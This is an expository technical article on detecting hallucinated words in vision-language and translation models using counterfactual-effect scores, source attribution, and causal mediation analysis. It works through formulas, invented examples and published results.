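# Counterfactual-effect scores for detecting hallucinated tokens in multimodal text generation

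## What the score measures and how it is checked

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and a text prompt and generates text, such as a caption, an answer to a question or a long description. Related models take video or sound. Their output is fluent whether or not it is correct, so a caption of an empty park may mention a dog that isn't there. Researchers call such content hallucination. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) point out in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* that many visually impaired users would rather have a correct caption than a complete one.

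A counterfactual-effect score is one way to find hallucinations without a person checking the image. The method runs the model over the same text twice, once with the real image and once with a substitute that carries little or no information, and records how much the probability of each word changes. If the probability hardly changes, the word depends little on the image and may be hallucinated. However, a word that depends heavily on the image can still be false.

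### How a false word gets into a caption

Models generate text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (2025) sets out the loop. A visual encoder turns the image into numerical vectors, an embedding layer does the same for the text, and a fusion module joins the two. A language model then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The most probable token joins the text, and the whole computation runs again until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. At each step the probability has the form

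p(token | input, prompt, prefix)

where the input is the image, video or sound and the prefix is the string of tokens already written. So the image is only one of three things that the next token depends on, and ten words into a caption the prefix alone has narrowed the choice a good deal.

A hallucinated token is a generated token whose content the input does not support. One common source is the language prior, the model's probabilities for the next token given only the text. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a blue orange. A model asked what color the orange is may confidently answer "orange", because that is nearly always the color given in text about oranges.

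Rohrbach and colleagues measured this in captioning systems from 2018. They trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict words from the preceding words alone, then checked which model's predictions the captioners' errors resembled. One captioner added a fork to its description of a plate of food with broccoli. The text-only model had ranked "fork" first, while the image-only model had predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. They also removed parts of one captioner step by step, and the versions that hallucinated more made errors closer to the text-only model's. In nearly all systems, the most frequently hallucinated object was a dining table, often after the word "sitting" or "top". One hallucinated word can also lead to another because it becomes part of the prefix, as when a hallucinated "dog" led to a hallucinated "frisbee".

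Other false words come from the picture. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) mapped which image regions drove the answers of LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open model, to counting questions. In one case the answer depended on the right region but the count was still wrong. Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens*, also list poor visual representations as a cause of hallucination separate from the language prior. Such a hallucination is a misperception that depends on the image, whereas one driven by the language prior would be about as likely to appear with no image.

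*VisER* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of object detection scores, gives an example of each. In a bathroom scene, the model mentions toothbrushes that are not there, because bathrooms, sinks and toothbrushes often appear together. In a picture of a skateboarder, it mentions a ski, and the support comes from poles and a moving body that are visible in the image.

### The basic score

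The counterfactual-effect score of a token, in its basic form, is

score = log p(token | input, prompt, prefix) − log p(token | counterfactual input, prompt, prefix)

with natural logarithms throughout. Zero means that the real image made no difference. A score of 0.69 means that it doubled the token's probability, 2.3 that it multiplied it by ten, and a negative score that it made the token less likely. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues derive the same quantity from Bayes' rule. The log-probability of a token with the image equals its log-probability from the text alone plus a gain from the image, and the score is that gain. They call it conditional pointwise mutual information, and use it to motivate a detector built from cheaper internal signals.

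The second run must score the original answer rather than generate a new one. When Xing and colleagues showed LLaVA-1.5 a painting and asked who had made it, the output named Leonardo da Vinci. With a fully blurred version, the output named Van Gogh in a differently built sentence, so the two answers could not be meaningfully compared word by word. They therefore used forced decoding, feeding the original answer through the model with the blurred image and reading off each token's probability in a single pass. The token scores add up to the log-ratio for the whole answer. Each score leaves out whatever the image contributed through earlier words, because the prefix stays fixed and the real image has already shaped it.

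In their painting example, removing the image barely changed the probabilities of "painting", "was", "by" and the punctuation, or of the later pieces of the artist's name, which follow almost automatically from its beginning. The probability of an answer's first token often did change, because that token determines the structure of the sentence, and Xing and colleagues excluded it when they selected visually relevant tokens.

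Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, write the score as a difference of losses and use it to choose training data. In their examples from the LLaVA-1.5 instruction data, "black" scored 6.08 and "lying" 5.99, while "a" scored 0.03 and "of" 0.01. Flagging low-scoring tokens as hallucinations could therefore produce many false positives, because captions are full of articles and prepositions.

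Lee and Hwang also held one answer fixed, about a white cat sitting next to its bowl, and changed the picture. The average score per token was 0.923 with the matching image, 0.409 with a cat of another color, and −0.520 with a dog. The signs are as expected for the matching image and the dog. With the cat of another color, the average is still clearly positive even though the answer contains a false word, so averaging over a sentence can hide a hallucinated token.

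The score also depends on the choice of counterfactual input. Hoche and colleagues remove the image, while Xing and colleagues, and Lee and Hwang, blur it. Shen and colleagues add noise up to step 900 of a 1,000-step scale, which leaves a faint trace of the scene. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a plain gray image, which is closer to average pixel values than a black or white one. None of these methods only removes information. A blank or noisy picture is unlike most of the model's training data, so some of the change in probability may come from the unfamiliar input.

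### Variants, and what each one loses

Shen and colleagues subtract the probability with the noisy image from the probability with the clean one and divide by the larger of the two, instead of taking logarithms. The result keeps the sign of the difference and stays between −1 and 1. They treat values from −0.25 up to 0.25 as unaffected by the image. A value of 0.25 corresponds to a log-ratio of about 0.29.

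Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *M2K-VDG*, a study of dialogue about videos, take the absolute value:

weight = | log p₁(token | question, prefix) − log p₂(token | video, audio, dialogue history, question, prefix) |

p₁ and p₂ come from two separately trained models, one of which never received the multimodal input. The absolute value keeps the size of the effect but discards its direction, so an image that strongly supports a word can get the same score as one that strongly counts against it. This is a problem for hallucination detection, but less of one for Liu and colleagues, who wanted to know which tokens deserve more weight in training.

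Hoche and colleagues compare the two whole next-token distributions, P with the image and Q without it, by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With M as the average of P and Q, and H as the entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads over the vocabulary, it is

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ [ H(P) + H(Q) ]

*Beyond Entropy* (2026) notes that the divergence is symmetric and lies between 0 and log 2, about 0.69. The upper bound is convenient because a plain log-ratio has no upper limit and can be large for a token whose probability is tiny in both runs. *Entropy Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that the divergence equals the mutual information between the next token and the visual condition. If a fair coin decided whether the model got the real image, the divergence would measure how much the next token reveals about the coin flip. It registers a shift in probability anywhere in the vocabulary, even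 when the chosen token's probability stays the same, but it does not depend on which token the model chose.

*VIG* (2026) uses another variant, the entropy without the image minus the entropy with it. The difference is positive when the image makes the prediction more certain. The paper also equates this difference with mutual information, but the two may differ for a single image.

A made-up example shows how these scores differ. At some step, "cat" has probability 0.9 with the image and 0.1 without it, while "dog" has 0.1 and 0.9. The signed score is 2.2 if the caption says "cat" and −2.2 if it says "dog". For either word, the absolute value is 2.2 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.37. The entropy difference is zero because the image changes which word is more likely but not how confident the prediction is. Only the signed forms can be used to detect which of the two words the image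 supports.

### Scores that need only one run

Researchers usually compare the counterfactual-effect score with two simpler quantities, both of which come free with the original generation. The negative log-likelihood of a token is

−log p(token | input, prompt, prefix)

and is high when the model gave its own word a low probability. Liu and colleagues, among others, call this per-token value perplexity; strictly, perplexity is the exponential of its average over a text. Entropy is

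−Σ p(w | input, prompt, prefix) log p(w | input, prompt, prefix)

summed over every token w in the vocabulary. It is high when the model had many live options, and like the divergence it ignores the option taken.

The counterfactual-effect score is a token's negative log-likelihood without the image minus its negative log-likelihood with the image. A token can have a low negative log-likelihood because the image shows the object or because the preceding text already made the token likely. The subtraction separates these two causes, which are mixed together in the value from a single run.

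### Four invented tokens

In this example with invented numbers, a model describes a photograph of a dog on a lawn. The photograph shows no frisbee or leash, but a dark strap on the ground looks rather like a leash. One version of the detector flags a token when its counterfactual-effect score is below 0.5, and the other does so when the token's negative log-likelihood is above 0.5.

| Token | True of the image? | Probability with image | Probability without image | Counterfactual-effect score | Negative log-likelihood |
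|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | yes | 0.80 | 0.05 | 2.77 | 0.22 |
| grass | yes | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.11 (flagged) | 0.69 (flagged) |
| frisbee | no | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.06 (flagged) | 0.11 |
| leash | no | 0.40 | 0.02 | 3.00 | 0.92 (flagged) |

"Frisbee" is a prior-driven hallucination. The prefix already mentions a dog at play, so the word is nearly certain with or without the picture. The counterfactual-effect score catches it, but negative log-likelihood misses it because the model gave the word a high probability. "Leash" is a misperception. The strap in the picture raised the word's probability twentyfold, which gives it the highest score of the four, so the counterfactual method accepts it as the best-supported word in the caption. Negative log-likelihood catches it because its probability was never very high.

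Both methods wrongly flag "grass". The lawn is there, but a reader could have guessed the word from the rest of the sentence, and the model split its probability between "grass" and other words for the same thing.

Moving the thresholds does not help, because any cut-off high enough to catch "leash" by its counterfactual-effect score also flags "dog", as does any cut-off low enough to catch "frisbee" by its negative log-likelihood. Flagging every token that either method flags would catch both false words here, but would also wrongly flag "grass".

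The score measures how much a word depends on the image, not whether the word is true of it. It therefore detects hallucinations only to the extent that false words tend to come from the model's prior and true words tend to need the image. How far these tendencies hold has to be tested empirically.

There is some evidence for the first half. *Revisit What You See* (2025) used forced decoding with and without the image and recorded the highest probability given to any object actually in the image and the highest given to any hallucinated object. At the steps where hallucinations occurred, hallucinated objects received 36.4 percent and real ones 32.0 percent with the image, compared with 35.2 and 30.3 percent without it. The image hardly changed the gap, and the paper attributes the errors to language priors. These figures are averages, though, and would not reveal a minority of strong misperceptions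 if there were one.

### Grading a detector

To grade a detector, researchers need to know which tokens really are hallucinated. Most studies of image captions take their labels from CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. It covers 80 kinds of object in MSCOCO, a large set of annotated photographs. The procedure splits a caption into words, makes them singular and uses a list of synonyms to map them to the 80 categories, so that "player" counts as a person; a special rule keeps "hot dog" from counting as a dog. An object that the caption names and the image's annotations lack is a hallucination. The two summary figures are

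CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

The annotations combine outlines that people drew around objects with captions that people wrote, because each source has gaps. Annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, and caption writers leave out much of what is visible. Using only one source inflated the hallucination rates. *THRONE* (2024) adds that the per-caption figure shows only whether a caption contains something false, not how much of it is false.

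A detector study needs the individual word labels behind these totals. *HaloProbe* (2026) describes the usual alignment, which assigns the label of a multi-token word to its first token. Chen and colleagues do the same, and score only the first mention of each object. Labeling the first token suits the counterfactual-effect score because a word's later tokens depend little on the image.

Two numbers then summarize performance over all thresholds. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector scores a randomly drawn hallucinated token as more suspicious than a randomly drawn correct one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The invented caption has two false and two true tokens, which form four false-true pairs. The counterfactual-effect score ranks "frisbee" as more suspicious than both true words and "leash" as less suspicious than both, so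 it gets two of the four pairs right, an AUROC of 0.5. Negative log-likelihood also gets 0.5, but it ranks "leash" above both true words and "frisbee" below them, which shows that two detectors can have the same AUROC and catch entirely different errors.

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector flags. A detector that flags tokens at random would get an AUPRC equal to the hallucination rate, which ran from 15 to 26 percent of objects in the six models that Chen and colleagues mainly tested. AUPRC is more informative than AUROC when the target class is rare, but it depends on which class is the target. Chen and colleagues use hallucinated objects as the target, while Hasanebrahimi and colleagues use correct ones. For entropy on the same 7-billion-parameter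 version of LLaVA-1.5, the two studies report similar AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, but Chen and colleagues report an AUPRC of 0.46 and Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report 0.88. The second AUPRC is much higher mainly because correct objects are common.

CHAIR labels have faults of their own, and Chen and colleagues list several:

- The matching ignores context. If a caption says that an empty park would be a great place for people to spend an afternoon, "people" counts as a hallucination.
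- It also confuses the color orange with the fruit. They dropped the word from their main analysis, and found that keeping it led to the same conclusions.
- It cannot count. A caption that puts two people in a picture of one person gets no penalty.

Such errors can raise or lower a detector's grade. "People" in the empty park probably has a low counterfactual-effect score, so a detector would get credit for flagging a correct word. The color "orange" probably has a high score, so a detector would lose credit for accepting a correct word. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes that researchers often also run CHAIR on human captions to control for annotation noise, and *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) supplements the string matching with a check by the language model GPT-4o.

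The restriction to 80 objects is harder to fix. Colors, positions, actions and numbers get no label, although colors and postures are among the highest-scoring words in Lee and Hwang's examples. Function words are also unlabeled, which makes the counterfactual-effect score look more accurate than it would on full captions, where it would raise false alarms on nearly every "of" and "the". *HalLoc* (2025) goes further, with a dataset for training detectors that locate hallucinations token by token and classify them by type.

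CHAIR also does not record why a word is false, so "frisbee" and "leash" get the same label. To separate them, Chen and colleagues feed the finished caption back to the model with a gray image and check whether it still predicts the same object. If it does, they class the hallucination as language-based. If not, they class it as image-sensitive, though the prior may still have contributed to some of these errors. The counterfactual-effect score makes almost the same comparison, so hallucinations in the language-based group are almost guaranteed to score low. The informative test is how many hallucinations fall outside that group.

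## Comparing two language models on biographies and translations

An early version of the with-and-without comparison involved no images. *Controlled Hallucinations* (Filippova, 2020) used it on WikiBio, a dataset for training models to turn a table of facts into a sentence. WikiBio pairs 728,321 infoboxes, the fact tables beside Wikipedia articles, with the first sentence of each article. The sentences were written independently of the tables, and 62 percent of them contain information missing from the table. A model trained on such pairs learns to add details that the table lacks. *Sticking to the Facts* (Tian, Narayan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Frank Lino, whose table has a birth date, a birthplace and the caption of an FBI surveillance photo. A standard model described him as a criminal defense attorney. The Wikipedia sentence calls him a member of a crime family, which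 the table doesn't support either.

### One model with the table, one without

Fillippova trained two models of the same design on the same sentences. The table model receives the table and the prefix, and the text-only model receives just the prefix. Both score the Wikipedia sentence by forced decoding. A token counts as unsupported if the table model's most probable token is a different one and the text-only model gives the actual token a higher probability than the table model does. The score of a sentence is the share of such tokens:

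hal(x, y) = (1/T) Σₜ [ ŷₜ ≠ yₜ and p₀(yₜ | prefix) > p₁(yₜ | x, prefix) ]

Here x is the table, y is a sentence of T tokens, ŷₜ is the table model's most probable token at step t, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities from the table model and the text-only model. The bracket equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

In Filippova's example, a table lists a person's profession, writer, but no nationality. The Wikipedia sentence is "first-name last-name is a french writer". After "is a", the table model puts most of its probability on "writer", leaving very little for "french". Without the table, the text-only model gives a small probability to each of many words, including "french". To use invented numbers, if the table model gives "french" a probability of 0.01 and the text-only model gives it 0.04, the counterfactual-effect score is log(0.01/0.04), or −1.39, and the token counts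 as unsupported. If the other five tokens count as supported, the sentence scores 1/6.

The second condition therefore amounts to requiring a negative counterfactual-effect score, which is much stricter than requiring a low one. All four invented tokens in the dog caption had positive scores, including the hallucinated "frisbee" at 0.06, so this rule would flag none of them. The first condition narrows the test further by excluding words like "is" and "a", which both models predict easily and which a simple threshold would often flag.

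The first condition also limits the method to text that the table model did not generate. Under greedy decoding, a model outputs its most probable token at every step, so on the table model's own greedy output, ŷₜ would always equal yₜ and the score would always be zero. Filippova's score is a way to find noise in training data, and it would need changes before it could detect hallucinations in a model's output.

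Training a second, text-only model has an advantage over blanking the first model's input, because the second model is trained without tables and so running it without one matches its training. Liu and colleagues' pair of video-dialogue models has the same advantage. However, two models can also differ for reasons unrelated to the table, such as randomness in training.

Nor is a text-only model always ignorant of the table's content, because the prefix may give it away. Tian and colleagues point out that if the training data contains only one person named Walter, and he is a pilot, an ordinary language model can learn "Walter is a pilot" as a fixed phrase. They reduced this problem by weakening the influence of source-specific words in the prefix on their text-only model. They also used that model differently. Their confidence score for a token is

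C = A + (1 − A) × p₀(token | prefix)

where A, between 0 and 1, estimates from the model's attention weights how much the table contributed. A high text-only probability raises confidence here because it marks a word as part of the usual template of a biography. In Fillippova's rule, it counts against the word. Both approaches make sense for some words: "born" is harmless when it comes from the language prior, while "attorney" is not.

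A more serious problem is that Filippova's table model learned from the same noisy sentences it is used to score. If biographies regularly mention a nationality that the table only hints at, the model learns to predict it, and the word is not flagged. The Wikipedia sentence "ozren nedoklan was a yugoslav footballer and manager" scores zero, although the table has no occupation field and does not mention "yugoslav". Filippova defends this score by arguing that the names of his clubs and his years as a manager imply both occupations. That is reasonable, but a score of zero shows only that the words were predictable from the table, or at least not less likely because of it, so they could still be wrong.

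### Turning the score into a control tag

Filippova kept the noisy sentences in the training data. She sorted the scores into five bands, each covering a fifth of the data, and added a tag for the band to the input of every training example. The new model learned what sentences in each band look like. At test time she always gave it the tag for the lowest band, to get sentences with as little unsupported content as possible. Tags for higher bands produced more unsupported content.

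A comparison tag of the same kind used word overlap, scoring each sentence by the share of its distinct words that do not appear in the table. Human raters judged sentences for 200 test tables, with three ratings for each sentence, and could count simple background knowledge as support. Coverage is the number of table cells whose content the sentence expresses.

| System | Fluent | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Coverage |
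|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 90% | 51% | 67% | 4.5 |
| With two-model tag | 96% | 66% | 80% | 4.5 |
| With word-overlap tag | 93% | 76% | 82% | 4.3 |
| Tian and colleagues | 95% | 68% | 92% | 4.1 |

The two-model tag raised faithfulness by 15 points without reducing coverage, a considerable gain for a method that doesn't change the architecture. The gain is more notable because the table model that computed the scores is the plain model in the first row. Half of that model's own sentences were not fully faithful, but its probabilities still helped identify noisy examples.

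Filippova writes that the two-model score produced better results than word overlap in the human evaluation, presumably because it allows for paraphrase and simple inference. In the table, the two-model score does better on fluency and coverage, but word overlap leads on faithfulness, the outcome that matters most here, by ten points, or by two if "mostly faithful" ratings are included. Part of that lead may come from length. Sentences from the word-overlap model averaged 17.8 tokens, against 18.7 for the two-model version, and a shorter sentence has fewer chances to include something false. However, word overlap has no obvious counterpart for a photograph, whereas the two-model score doesn't require the input and output to share a vocabulary.

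Keeping the noisy examples scored better than dropping them. When Filippova trained only on the cleanest fifth of the data by word overlap, precision, measured automatically against the table and the reference, was 76.3 and recall was 37.7. Training on all the data with word-overlap tags gave 79.5 and 40.9.

These results show that the score is useful for training, but not how often a flagged token was really unsupported, because the raters judged finished sentences rather than the flags. Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation*, object to reducing a sentence to one number. In their example, a sentence gives a cyclist's name and sport correctly but adds a birth date and nationality that are not in the table. A single tag treats the whole sentence as noisy, including the correct parts.

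Rebuffel and colleagues labeled individual words based on how often each word occurs together with a given table entry across the dataset, then averaged over the words of each statement. Against human labels on 300 sentences, their method had an accuracy of 87.5 percent, a precision of 80.6 percent, and a recall of 59.8 percent, so it missed about four in ten hallucinated words. Filippova's formula also makes a decision for each token before averaging, but Rebuffel and colleagues compared their system only with her word-overlap version, so they did not measure the accuracy of the two-model flags.

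### Source contribution in machine translation

A translation model also generates each token from an input and a prefix, but its input is a source sentence instead of a table. Researchers had long suspected that hallucinated translations arise when the prefix influences the model more than the source does. In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) introduced a way to measure this influence. They started from the value that the model gave its top-ranked next token and passed it backward through the network, dividing it among the inputs at every layer while keeping the total constant. Each source token and prefix token receives a share, and the shares add up to 1.

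This is attribution, which divides the credit for a prediction between the source and the prefix within one run. It does not measure how the prediction would change if the source were removed. If the source and the prefix both point strongly to the same word, attribution may give the source half the credit, even though removing the source would barely change the word's probability. The shares are also unsigned in the version that Voita and colleagues used, so they cannot show that the source made a word less likely.

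In English-French translation, the source share fell as the prefix grew longer. It also dropped sharply when Voita and colleagues replaced the prefix with part of an unrelated sentence, even if the replacement was only one token. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, found a similar drop with another attribution method, ALTI+. At each layer, ALTI+ splits a token's new representation into a sum of vectors, one from each contributing token, and gives larger shares to vectors closer to the sum, then combines the shares across layers. ALTI+ stops before the final step that turns the representation into word probabilities, so it cannot explain why the model preferred one word to another.

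Both groups had provoked the failures by disturbing the prefix. To study failures that occur naturally, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, translated about 1.3 million German sentences into English and collected the translations that various detectors flagged as most suspicious. Professional translators labeled 3,415 of them. About 60 percent were correct and 294 were hallucinations. Some hallucinations repeated a phrase over and over, and others were partly or entirely unrelated to the source. One German sentence about opening the windows and marveling at the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

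Sequence log-probability, the average log-likelihood of the tokens, was the best detector that did not need a human reference translation. Several methods built specifically to detect hallucinations did worse. Counting repeated phrases found only 32 of the 86 repetitive hallucinations, and most translations flagged for unusual attention to the end of the source were correct.

Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, then tested source contribution on the same data. They used ALTI+ to compute the source's total contribution to each token, averaged it over the translation, and treated a low average as a sign of hallucination. They also tested LaBSE, a separate model that measures how similar in meaning two sentences in different languages are.

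| Detector | AUROC, all hallucinations | Precision at 90% recall, all hallucinations | AUROC, fully detached | Precision at 90% recall, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 0.830 | 13.9% | 0.935 | 31.0% |
| Source contribution | 0.849 | 12.5% | 0.987 | 67.4% |
| LaBSE similarity | 0.917 | 25.9% | 0.985 | 70.3% |

For translations completely unrelated to the source, source contribution had more than twice the precision of log-probability and nearly matched LaBSE. Over all hallucinations, it was no better than log-probability. A precision of 12.5 percent means seven false alarms for every hallucination found. That is only slightly better than flagging at random, which would give 9.5 percent, the share of the dataset that Dale and colleagues count as hallucinations (323 translations). They suggest that averaging is the cause, since a few words detached from the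 source barely change the mean of a long translation, much like the one false color in Lee and Hwang's cat example.

The dataset also has a selection effect. It contains only translations that at least one earlier detector flagged, so it omits hallucinations that all of those detectors missed.

### Hallucinations that still draw on the source

In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023), Xu, Agrawal and colleagues altered English source sentences by misspelling words, capitalizing them or inserting a random token at the start, and had a model translate them into Chinese. They kept 2,200 cases in which the original sentence had a decent translation and the altered one produced something entirely different. Using the same attribution method as Voita and colleagues, they found that the source share was about 0.1 higher in the hallucinations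 than in the normal translations, which goes against the idea that hallucinations rely less on the source.

In the hallucinations, the source contribution was concentrated on a few source tokens, especially near the beginning, and hardly moved as the translation went on. In a normal translation, it shifts from one source word to another as the model works through the sentence. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier with fewer than 400 parameters on these patterns and tested it on natural translations that people had labeled. It reached an AUROC of 0.914 on 423 German-English translations and 0.965 on 408 English-Chinese ones. Without the feature for unchanging contributions, the figures fell to 0.766 and 0.800.

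The conflict with the earlier studies may arise largely because the groups disturbed different things. When Voita and colleagues and Ferrando and colleagues put something odd in the prefix, the source share fell. It rose slightly when Xu and colleagues put something odd in the source. An odd source token can set off a hallucination precisely because the model responds to it, which makes the error resemble a misperception.

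The natural data does not settle the question. Dale and colleagues measured the total source share on natural hallucinations and found it low for the fully detached ones. Xu and colleagues' classifier used only the distribution of contributions among source tokens, so their test on natural hallucinations did not examine the total. The two groups also used different attribution methods. The safest conclusion is that a low source share is a good sign of a fully detached translation, at least in the German-English model that Dale and colleagues tested, and that a high share is weak evidence of a correct one.

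The studies also disagree about log-probability. It was the best simple detector for Guerreiro and colleagues, but Xu and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.377 and 0.498, at or below chance. Their German-English test used legal texts, far from the model's training data. They found that the model could give low probabilities to correct translations with rare words and high probabilities to hallucinations made of common words.

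*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) is a broader test, using human-labeled translations in 18 language directions from one multilingual model. On a version of AUROC that also accounts for severity, log-probability scored 0.79 for whole sentences and source contribution scored 0.74. The order reversed when the researchers produced artificial hallucinations by weakening the model's internal connection to the source, with log-probability scoring 0.72 and source contribution 0.83. A measure of source contribution has an advantage when researchers have deliberately reduced that contribution, so results on artificial hallucinations are a poor guide to results on natural ones.

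In *HalOmi*, Dale and colleagues also tested removal directly by computing the basic counterfactual-effect score for each word, with an empty source sentence as the counterfactual input. For languages with plenty of training data, this score detected hallucinated words better than plain log-probability. Source contribution measured by attribution also outperformed log-probability and was the best single method overall. Combining attribution with log-probability improved detection noticeably, which suggests that they detect partly different errors. Log-probability tends to flag the beginnings of words and sentences, where the model is least certain, while attribution tends to flag the ends of words, which can be predicted from the words' first pieces.

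The labels in this test favor methods that measure dependence on the source. Annotators marked a word as hallucinated only if they could find no source word plausibly connected to it. Otherwise, they counted the error as a mistranslation. Guerreiro and colleagues likewise excluded mistranslated names. These rules remove many of the errors that correspond to misperceptions in image captions. CHAIR labels for captions include such errors, so a method that does well on translations may do worse on captions.

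Newer translation systems also make the problem harder. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) examined translations by large language models for a commercial translation service and found that added content was often a few fluent words that suited the context. LaBSE, which did very well on fully detached translations, was inadequate for detecting these additions. In one case, an English sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" became a Dutch sentence about North Korea's program. The source never names the country, but its mention of nuclear and ballistic missiles probably makes "North Korea" far more likely than an empty source would, so the counterfactual-effect score would tend to rate the addition as well supported.

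## Masked image regions and the causal graph of a caption

A captioning model uses the image to choose every word, so the image affects each later word both directly and through the words already written. In *See or Guess*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) use causal inference to separate these two effects, and use the result to train captioning models to stop guessing. BLIP, a widely used captioning model, accurately described a photograph containing a bicycle, but when they masked the bicycle or turned it into a tree, it wrongly mentioned a man sitting on a bench by a river. Men and rivers often appear together in the training data.

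### Two routes from the image to a word

A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. For one step of a caption it has three arrows:

- image → next token
- image → prefix
- prefix → next token

The prefix is a mediator, a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of its usual causes. Masking part of a photograph intervenes on the image, and forced decoding intervenes on the prefix.

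Write Y(I, M) for the probability of a token when the model receives image I and prefix M. I* is the counterfactual image, M_I is the prefix the model writes from the real image, and M_I* is the prefix it writes from the counterfactual one. Then

total effect = Y(I, M_I) − Y(I*, M_I*)

natural direct effect = Y(I, M_I*) − Y(I*, M_I*)

total indirect effect = Y(I, M_I) − Y(I, M_I*)

The total effect is the sum of the other two. The direct effect is called natural because the prefix takes the value it would have had with the counterfactual image.

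In the paper's main example, a photograph shows a man in a yellow shirt training a black poodle. Cao and colleagues cover the poodle with a black rectangle, and the model captions the masked photograph "A man in a yellow shirt is stretching in a field," which mentions neither the dog nor the training. The total effect compares the probability of "black poodle" given the real photograph and the words "A man in a yellow shirt training a" with its probability given the masked photograph and words from the new caption. The natural direct effect keeps the new caption's words and changes only the photograph, so it measures how much a visible poodle raises the probability of "black poodle" in a sentence about stretching. The total indirect effect is the change in probability when the original caption's words replace the new ones while the poodle stays visible.

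Masking one region is a narrower change than blanking the whole image. The man and the field are still there, and his posture may suggest a dog. A small effect means that the word did not need that region, but it may still have needed the rest of the picture. (Region masking can also check a finished caption, one named object at a time.)

### What forced decoding leaves out

The counterfactual-effect score matches none of these three quantities. It changes the image but keeps the prefix from the real image in both runs, so in this notation, with logarithms of the probabilities, it is Y(I, M_I) − Y(I*, M_I). *Counterfactual VQA* (2020), a study of language bias in answering questions about images, has a name for this quantity. It points out that the total effect also splits a different way, into a total direct effect and a natural indirect effect:

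total direct effect = Y(I, M_I) − Y(I*, M_I)

natural indirect effect = Y(I*, M_I) − Y(I*, M_I*)

On a model's own caption, then, the score is the total direct effect, and it omits the natural indirect effect. To see how much that can matter, suppose the caption says "dog" instead of "black poodle", and that the model gives "dog" these invented probabilities:

| | After "… training a" (prefix from the real image) | After "… stretching in a" (prefix from the masked image) |
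|---|---|---|
| Real image | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Masked image | 0.60 | 0.001 |

The total effect, as a log-ratio, is log(0.80/0.001), or 6.7, meaning that the image made this word 800 times as likely. The counterfactual-effect score is only log(0.80/0.60), or 0.3, so a detector using the 0.5 threshold from the earlier dog caption would flag "dog" as hallucinated. The remaining 6.4 is the natural indirect effect, which is large because the earlier word "training" already carries most of the information the image provides for predicting "dog".

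The natural direct effect in the same table is log(0.02/0.001), or 3.0, ten times the total direct effect. Both are legitimate measures of the direct route. They differ because the image adds little after "training a" and a lot after "stretching in a". *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first presented in 2001) explains that the indirect route is harder to measure because holding the mediator constant isolates a direct effect, but no variable can be held constant to isolate an indirect one.

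When the text comes from another source, as in Filippova's scoring of Wikipedia sentences, neither input produced the prefix. The comparison is then a controlled direct effect, in which the mediator is fixed at a value the researcher chooses. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019), a later paper with the same main title as Pearl's, gives the formula alongside the natural effects.

The fixed prefix most obviously distorts the scores of repeated words. Once the word "dog" has appeared in a caption, a second "dog" is easy to predict without the image. Chen and colleagues' rule of scoring only the first mention of each object avoids this problem, but it does not help when an earlier verb or adjective makes the first mention easy to predict.

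Using the total effect would keep a detector from flagging the true "dog", but it can also make the detector miss hallucinations. Suppose a model mistakes a bush for a dog and then adds a frisbee because dogs and frisbees go together. The image caused "dog", and through "dog" it caused "frisbee", so the total effect attributes both false words to the image. Forced decoding attributes only "dog" to the image and can still flag "frisbee". Whether ignoring the indirect route helps a detector overall depends on how often the earlier words are right.

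*Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) gives direct evidence that the route through written words is strong. It tested CapImagine, a model that describes imagined visual content in words before answering a question about an image. The experimenters removed the answer, had another language model rewrite the description so that it led to a wrong conclusion, and let CapImagine answer again. The altered text had a pronounced effect on the answer. However, CapImagine writes its description to reach an answer, and the words of an ordinary caption may have less effect.

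Outside machine learning, natural effects are difficult to estimate, because Y(I, M_I*) combines one treatment with the mediator value that a different treatment would have produced. In a drug trial, it would be the outcome for a patient who takes the drug but has the blood pressure they would have had without it. Statisticians have to infer such values under assumptions. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) describes an assumption that is necessary in most settings, which is that no variable the treatment changes affects both the mediator and the outcome. A captioning model violates this assumption, because the image changes the visual encoder's features, and those features affect both the prefix and the next token. The violation does no harm here, because a researcher can feed the real photograph and the other caption's words into the model and read off the probability.

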